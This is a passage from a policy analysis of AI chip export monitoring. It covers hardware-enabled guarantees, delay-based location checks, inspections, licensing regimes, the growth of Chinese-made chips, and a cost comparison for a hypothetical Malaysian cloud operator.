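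Governments could use the device only to verify, or also to block forbidden work. For blocking, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve any change to the rules, so that no single government could turn the device against another's data centres.

China would be unlikely to accept a guarantee processor that only Americans had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that engineers from both sides could review an existing design line by line or develop a new one together. If the two sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to cheat, but either side might be able to stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong outputs.

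Both sides would also have to monitor production. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1,000).

Estimates of how long this would take vary. Petrie and colleagues say only that reaching a very high standard of security "could take several years". In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a longer estimate for on-chip mechanisms in general, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Retrofitting could shorten the second stage, because governments wouldn't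 have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. But in April 2026 Ansari still classed this kind of metering as needing research, with no working prototype.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the device into new chips, adding it to existing ones, or changing only firmware or software. For Chinese chips, the firmware option would probably need Huawei's help.

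Petrie and colleagues hoped that US export rules would first require secure hardware in data centres in countries in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, and that governments could later extend its use to an international agreement. The US has since repealed the Diffusion Rule. The plan wouldn't have put this hardware in China anyway, because China was not in the middle tier.

### Supplier leverage or consent

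Some researchers think countries will accept monitoring mainly in return for chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. The agreement would begin with a registry of chips and later add random audits and features on the chips themselves. Belfield calls access to chips a key incentive to take part, but that incentive is weaker for a country that can make its own.

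Ansari adds that the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking may last only about as long as it takes to develop the monitoring hardware. On this view, if China becomes self-sufficient a year sooner, the United States and its allies have one less year to trade chips for monitoring.

That leverage could last longer than China's progress suggests, because Nvidia makes so much more than Huawei. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, 5% of Nvidia's output would provide more computing power than all of Huawei's. An offer of that size should interest any government that wants more AI computing. But Beijing kept out most of the H200s its companies had ordered, so it evidently values its own industry enough to turn down a lot of computing power. Washington would also have to be willing to sell, and Congress is moving to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China.

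The opposing view is that any agreement with China needs its consent, whoever makes the chips. American inspectors can't enter a data centre in Shenzhen without permission. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even a worldwide FlexHEG system couldn't stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the device. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that verification needs some participation from the countries being monitored. They think export controls help by reducing how many governments have to take part, but China would still have to.

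If consent is what matters, the main question is why China would give it. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless the major powers come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In their simple model, countries keep to an agreement if they believe racing ahead carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, don't value winning the race much more than the existing balance of power, and can detect cheating before the cheater's chance of winning exceeds about 75%. Chinese-made chips affect only the last condition, because a country might cheat for longer before being caught if it has chips that other countries haven't counted.

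There is little evidence for the claim, sometimes made by people who stress consent, that tracking chips without China's consent destroys the trust an agreement would need. China's internet regulator did cite American tracking plans against the H20, but Beijing's later decisions had more to do with protecting its chipmakers. But Aarne and Petrie warn that very suspicious governments may reject any existing design and insist on a new one. If Washington had spent years using Nvidia's attestation to catch smugglers, Chinese negotiators might refuse anything based on it, and starting again could take years.

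Petrie and colleagues expect early use of the hardware in export controls to increase confidence in it, because engineers would find its flaws. Avellar and Grunewald also think that methods for verifying exports could help monitor future agreements. Early use might lead Chinese engineers to trust the mechanism but also lead Chinese officials to trust Washington less.

The consent argument seems stronger for China, which already makes its own chips and has refused many American ones. Leverage should work better on countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which don't make their own and have already accepted conditions in return for chips.

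### How much the pace matters

A hypothetical example shows how a faster move to Chinese-made chips would weaken monitoring. Suppose China has a fixed 100 units of imported computing power, all on chips with a monitoring feature, and 30 units on Chinese chips without the feature.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported, with the feature | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
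| Chinese-made, growing 60% a year | 30 | 48 | 77 | 123 | 315 |
| Chinese-made, growing 75% a year | 30 | 53 | 92 | 161 | 492 |

The time until Chinese chips overtake imported ones is

years = ln(100 ÷ 30) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

On this estimate, Chinese chips would overtake imported ones in about 31 months at 60% growth and 26 months at 75%, a difference of about five months. The security mandate alone would probably have a much smaller effect. If it raised growth from 60% to 61%, Chinese chips would overtake imported ones about 12 days sooner. The effect of faster growth would increase if it lasted. After five years, inspectors would have over 50% more Chinese chips to find and monitor at 75% growth than at 60%.

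Real estimates suggest that inside China this has already happened. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the computing power available to Chinese companies, roughly to the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
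| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Chinese-made chips had about twice the computing power of legal imports, and about as much as legal and smuggled imports together. They were behind only if rented chips count as imports, in which case they would overtake the foreign total after about 19 months at 60% growth or 16 months at 75%. This may happen sooner, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone would nearly double the Chinese-made total. But the calculation holds the foreign total constant, and more smuggling or renting would cause a delay.

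Assuming that the imported chips can be monitored is also optimistic. By ChinaTalk's figures, about three quarters of the legally imported computing power is on H800s and H20s, which could probably sign a location check if their owners agreed. The rest is mostly on older Nvidia chips. Owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to agree to such checks, and no American law has yet required location checks on any of these chips.

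For an agreement, the amount of unmonitored computing power matters more than its share of the total. Chinese-made chips already had about nine times the peak computing power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size that a leading developer might use. An agreement that ignored these chips would leave China plenty of room to cheat, even though they are spread among many owners and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on them suggests that such training is hard. Inspectors would need a way to monitor Huawei's chips even if China's chip industry stopped growing. FlexHEG is still years from ready, so slowing the industry by a few months would gain little time.

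## How to write chip security requirements that lose fewer buyers

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act leaves most of the design to the Commerce Department, whose choices would affect how many foreign buyers object. A cloud company worried about exposing its customers wants different safeguards from one worried that the US government will switch off its machines. Most safeguards also make it a little harder to catch smugglers.

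### Ten ways to check on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald chose ten methods they think governments and companies could introduce within about a year. They rated each for maturity, effectiveness and how much access it needs to the owner's premises or records. Even a state-backed smuggler would find a method rated "high" for effectiveness hard to evade, while a smuggler with moderate resources could defeat one rated "low".

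| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs that an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
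| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter customer checks by exporters | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
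| Audits of the computing power sold to each cloud customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. Some buyers would dispute the "not invasive" rating for delay-based checks, which need a firmware update and regular replies from the chip.

Random return requests are the least familiar method. An official picks chips by serial number, and the owner has 24–48 hours to ship them to a US embassy or similar office, which is hard if the chips have been smuggled to Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace broken chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. But if smugglers had taken 5% of that operator's chips, officials would have to request about 60 chips for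 a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60), which would more than double the number of chips the operator swaps.

CSET disagrees about this method. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. He said mail-in checks, video and inventory software were not secure enough. The two groups still recommend much the same combination of delay-based checks and inspections.

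### What the checks cost

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. A few inspections would still cost less in total than the worldwide network of servers that delay-based checks need. CSET describes the overall cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

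*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same study for a much higher total of under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5–12.5 million *a year* for the servers. They are describing a system "at scale", so the lower figure may be for a smaller one.

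Even the higher estimate, $12.5 million a year, comes to only $12.50 per chip when spread over a million exported chips, and an H200 costs about $27,000. But these estimates cover only firmware and servers, not the work of investigating failed checks. Hoefer warns that honest companies would spend time and money reporting false positives. If a million chips were each checked once a month and one check in 1,000 failed by mistake, officials and companies would have 1,000 false alarms to resolve each month. In 2025 BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. Commerce could avoid most of this work by letting a chip retry several times before anyone opens an inquiry, though this would give smugglers a few extra days.

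### Country or building

An operator that doesn't want outsiders to map its data centres would rather prove only that its chips aren't in China. CNAS has recommended software that lets owners do this. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, one fast reply to a server in Singapore is enough to prove this, and the record need only show that the chip passed. The June 2026 text focuses on chips that go illegally to China and similar destinations, so a country-level check should usually satisfy it.

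Officials would lose some early warning. Smugglers often move chips to a shell company in the same country before sending them on, and a chip moved across town would still pass the check if someone switched it on there. Commerce would need inspectors to confirm the site, because delay-based checks can't determine which building a chip is in. Every unexplained tenth of a millisecond of delay adds about 10 km to the chip's possible distance.

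An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which servers regularly confirm that they are still together without revealing their location. Stealing 50 of 1,000 servers would set off an alarm, but smuggling all 1,000 together might not, so the group would still need an occasional location check.

### What records to keep

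The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that a delay-based location check sends very little data, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. But months of replies to these checks would still show how fast an operator is expanding, and Hoefer fears that tracking could broadcast the locations of sensitive sites.

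Commerce could require the server operator to delete records of successful checks after, say, 90 days and to give BIS details only of unexplained failures. Hackers would then have less to steal, but investigators who came to suspect a company in 2029 couldn't look up where its chips had been in 2028. Short retention would also make it harder to follow another of CSET's recommendations, that a single body should know every chip's intended location even after several resales. That body would need a permanent register of owners, but it wouldn't need to keep every reply.

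Checks on how customers use chips reveal much more. In the cloud audits that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a provider reports twice a year how much computing each customer used, calculated as

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer that rented 500 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization would show up in an audit as having run about 5 × 10²³ operations. A competitor that saw this figure could estimate how large a model the customer had trained. If Washington also wants such audits, it would lose fewer buyers by keeping them separate from location checks and limiting them to very large customers. However, a customer could then stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers.

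### Software, hardware and published code

Existing chips can respond to a location check after a firmware update. New hardware might resist tampering better, but it wouldn't cover chips already sold, and buyers couldn't easily inspect it. A rule that requires only software therefore addresses buyers' fear of hidden components.

Its main weakness is that someone might steal a chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. That is promising, but far from proof that it works on a million chips whose owners are trying to fool it. Until something like it is ready, inspectors could have a sample of chips sign a message in front of them.

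Publishing the code, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence, helps ease buyers' suspicion that a location check secretly does something else. A ministry's engineers could compile the code themselves and confirm that the result matches the program on their machines. Smugglers could read it too, but this should weaken the check only slightly, because the check relies on the secret key and the speed of light. Buyers would still have to trust the closed firmware underneath.

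### Who runs the servers

Fleet Intelligence relies on Nvidia's own servers. This is quick and cheap for everyone, but an American supplier ends up monitoring its customers while helping BIS audit them. The US government also has reason to doubt this arrangement, since Nvidia might lose a large customer each time it finds smuggling.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would address the US government's doubts better than the buyer's. Even if the third party has no stake in chip sales, a buyer in Malaysia won't see it as very independent, because it needs BIS's approval to stay in business.

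The buyer's own government could run the servers instead. Malaysia's trade ministry already requires permits for exports of American AI chips, so it could collect the replies and tell BIS about failures. This would answer many worries about sovereignty, but a government courting data-centre investment might be slow to report a big investor. An auditor's server in Singapore and the ministry's in Kuala Lumpur could also check the same chips. Neither the auditor nor the ministry would have to rely on the other's clock, and the ministry would see everything the auditor saw. Using both servers would cost more, and two organizations would hold the data instead of one.

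### A ban on remote disabling

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act says only that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches. A ban would bar Commerce from requiring them under any law, and bar exporters from installing or using them. The Act's supporters have little reason to object to a ban, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it doesn't want kill switches.

Under a ban, Washington could not shut down chips that it later located in Shenzhen. The ban would also rule out Representative Bill Foster's proposed operating licences, at least for the chips it covered. The benefit is harder to judge, but a ban would probably reassure companies more than governments, because a company could write it into a contract and claim damages if the supplier broke it, while a government would still worry that Congress might repeal it.

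### One rule for everyone, or only for risky countries

Limiting the check to places such as Malaysia and Thailand saves money and avoids annoying buyers in Japan. But it also signals to Malaysian and Thai companies that Washington trusts them less, and it gives smugglers a reason to move to a country that isn't on the list.

The check would look less like foreign surveillance if it also applied to American data centres. Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security, according to Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. If American companies ran the same software as Malaysian ones, they would also have a reason to find and fix its flaws. But any flaw would then expose American sites too, and officials would be checking many chips that smugglers are less likely to take. Congress would also have to extend the Act to chips inside the United States.

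Foreign operators have commercial reasons to want equal treatment. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, two former US officials discuss how November's remote-access rule could move Chinese tenants from Johor, in southern Malaysia, to data centres near Washington, because the rule doesn't apply inside the United States. A location check wouldn't reveal who was renting the chips, but an operator in Johor that lost its tenants this way might well suspect that American security rules protect American companies. Commerce could reduce this suspicion by using one technical standard everywhere and checking more often where smuggling is common.

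### Easier licences in return for consent

Washington could also offer faster access to chips to buyers who accept the check. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes easier access to foreign markets for companies that build in security features. BIS included a version of this in the AI Diffusion Rule, which required data-centre operators seeking a special authorization to be able to show that chips had stayed in the approved country. The rule named delay-based checks as one way to do this. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many operators would have accepted these terms.

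This approach addresses Southeast Asian companies' most common complaint, which is about licences rather than tracking. But officials would have no location data on buyers who declined the check, although they could examine those buyers' applications more closely. The offer is also valuable only while the ordinary route is slow, so officials who want more companies to accept the check have a reason to keep that route slow.

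Putting the reward in writing would help, such as by promising to decide within 30 days on any application from a company whose chips have passed every check for a year. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method during a test period, after which BIS could require the best one. Buyers might like the initial choice but hesitate to accept a check that could change two years later, so BIS should say in advance what it will never add.

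### A Malaysian company with 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has 10,000 H200s, worth about $270 million. It rents out every chip around the clock for $3 an hour, so it earns $720,000 a day. Apart from the estimates for the server network, the figures in this example are invented.

Under the first regime, inspectors visit four times a year at $50,000 a visit. They receive a rack map, an inventory and shipping records in advance, then ask to see 300 chips picked at random. If 100 chips, or 1%, are missing, they have about a 95% chance of noticing (1 − 0.99^300). But smugglers who remove a chip the day after a visit have three months to get it to China before the next one, and inspectors who only read labels could be fooled by dummies like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

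In the second regime, the chips respond to an independent auditor's servers every day. If a million chips share the network, this company's share of the annual cost is $25,000–125,000. The auditor knows within a day if a chip stops responding, but it doesn't know whether the chip has been stolen or is waiting for repair, so it may need to send someone to look.

The third regime requires each chip to renew a licence every 30 days to keep running. The servers might cost about as much as in the second regime, although making the chips enforce the licence would take more engineering. The company would worry most about losing income. A one-day failure of the licensing system could cost it $720,000. If it thought there was a 2% chance each year that Washington would withhold renewals for six months, its expected loss would be about $2.6 million a year. Year-long licences would make a short failure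 much less dangerous, but they would let a smuggled chip run for up to a year.

| | Inspection only | Delay-based checks by an auditor | Renewable operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $200,000 | $25,000–125,000, plus follow-up visits | Similar servers, plus an expected loss of $2.6 million |
| Data disclosed | Layout, inventory and shipping records | Each chip's identity, rough location and when it answers | Much the same, depending on the design |
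| Assurance | Good on the day of a visit, weaker between visits | Daily, but a missing reply needs an explanation | Smuggled chips stop within 30 days unless someone breaks the mechanism |
| Reason to buy elsewhere | Visitors inside the data centre | False alarms, or fear of stricter rules later | Washington could close the business |

For this company, delay-based checks with an occasional inspection seem the best option. They cost less than a day's income, and a mistake would lead to an inquiry rather than a shutdown. A company that handles secret government work might prefer inspection, because its chips may have no outside connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that on-site audits would accommodate such data centres.

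The speed of the licence matters far more to the company than the price of the check. If accepting the auditor's servers got the company its chips five months sooner, it would earn about $108 million more in rent. If the check didn't speed up approval, the company would find it harder to justify to its directors, even at $25,000 a year.

Huawei could probably fill an order of this size. DeepSeek found that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. If an H200 is treated as equal to an H100, the buyer would need nearly 17,000 910Cs, about 1% of Huawei's expected output in 2026. The buyer would also have to rework its software and risk trouble with BIS. That seems a lot of effort to avoid a daily location check, but it might be worth it for part of the buyer's business if the alternative were a licence that the US government could refuse to renew.

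Under any of the three regimes, the company would still need a licence under the remote-access rule to rent more than about 8% of its chips to Chinese firms.

### Buyers that better design can't keep

Good design helps when a buyer worries about what a security check discloses or interrupts. An operator concerned about its customers' privacy can read the code to confirm that it deletes old records, and one that fears a shutdown can insist on a check that can't disable anything. Good design does less to reassure a government worried about American policy in ten years, because the Commerce Department can limit a mechanism but can't bind a future Congress.

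The design of security requirements makes no difference to a government that wants domestic chips for their own sake, which seems to have been Beijing's main reason for restricting the H20 and H200. A Malaysian auditor, published code and a ban on kill switches wouldn't have changed its decision, because none of them brings customers to Chinese memory factories.

Commerce could tell these buyers apart by asking what change would make them accept the check. A cloud company in Jakarta might ask for a local auditor or shorter retention of records, and Commerce could decide whether the sale justified a weaker check. If a government would refuse the same chip even without a check, weakening the check would make smuggling easier without winning the order.
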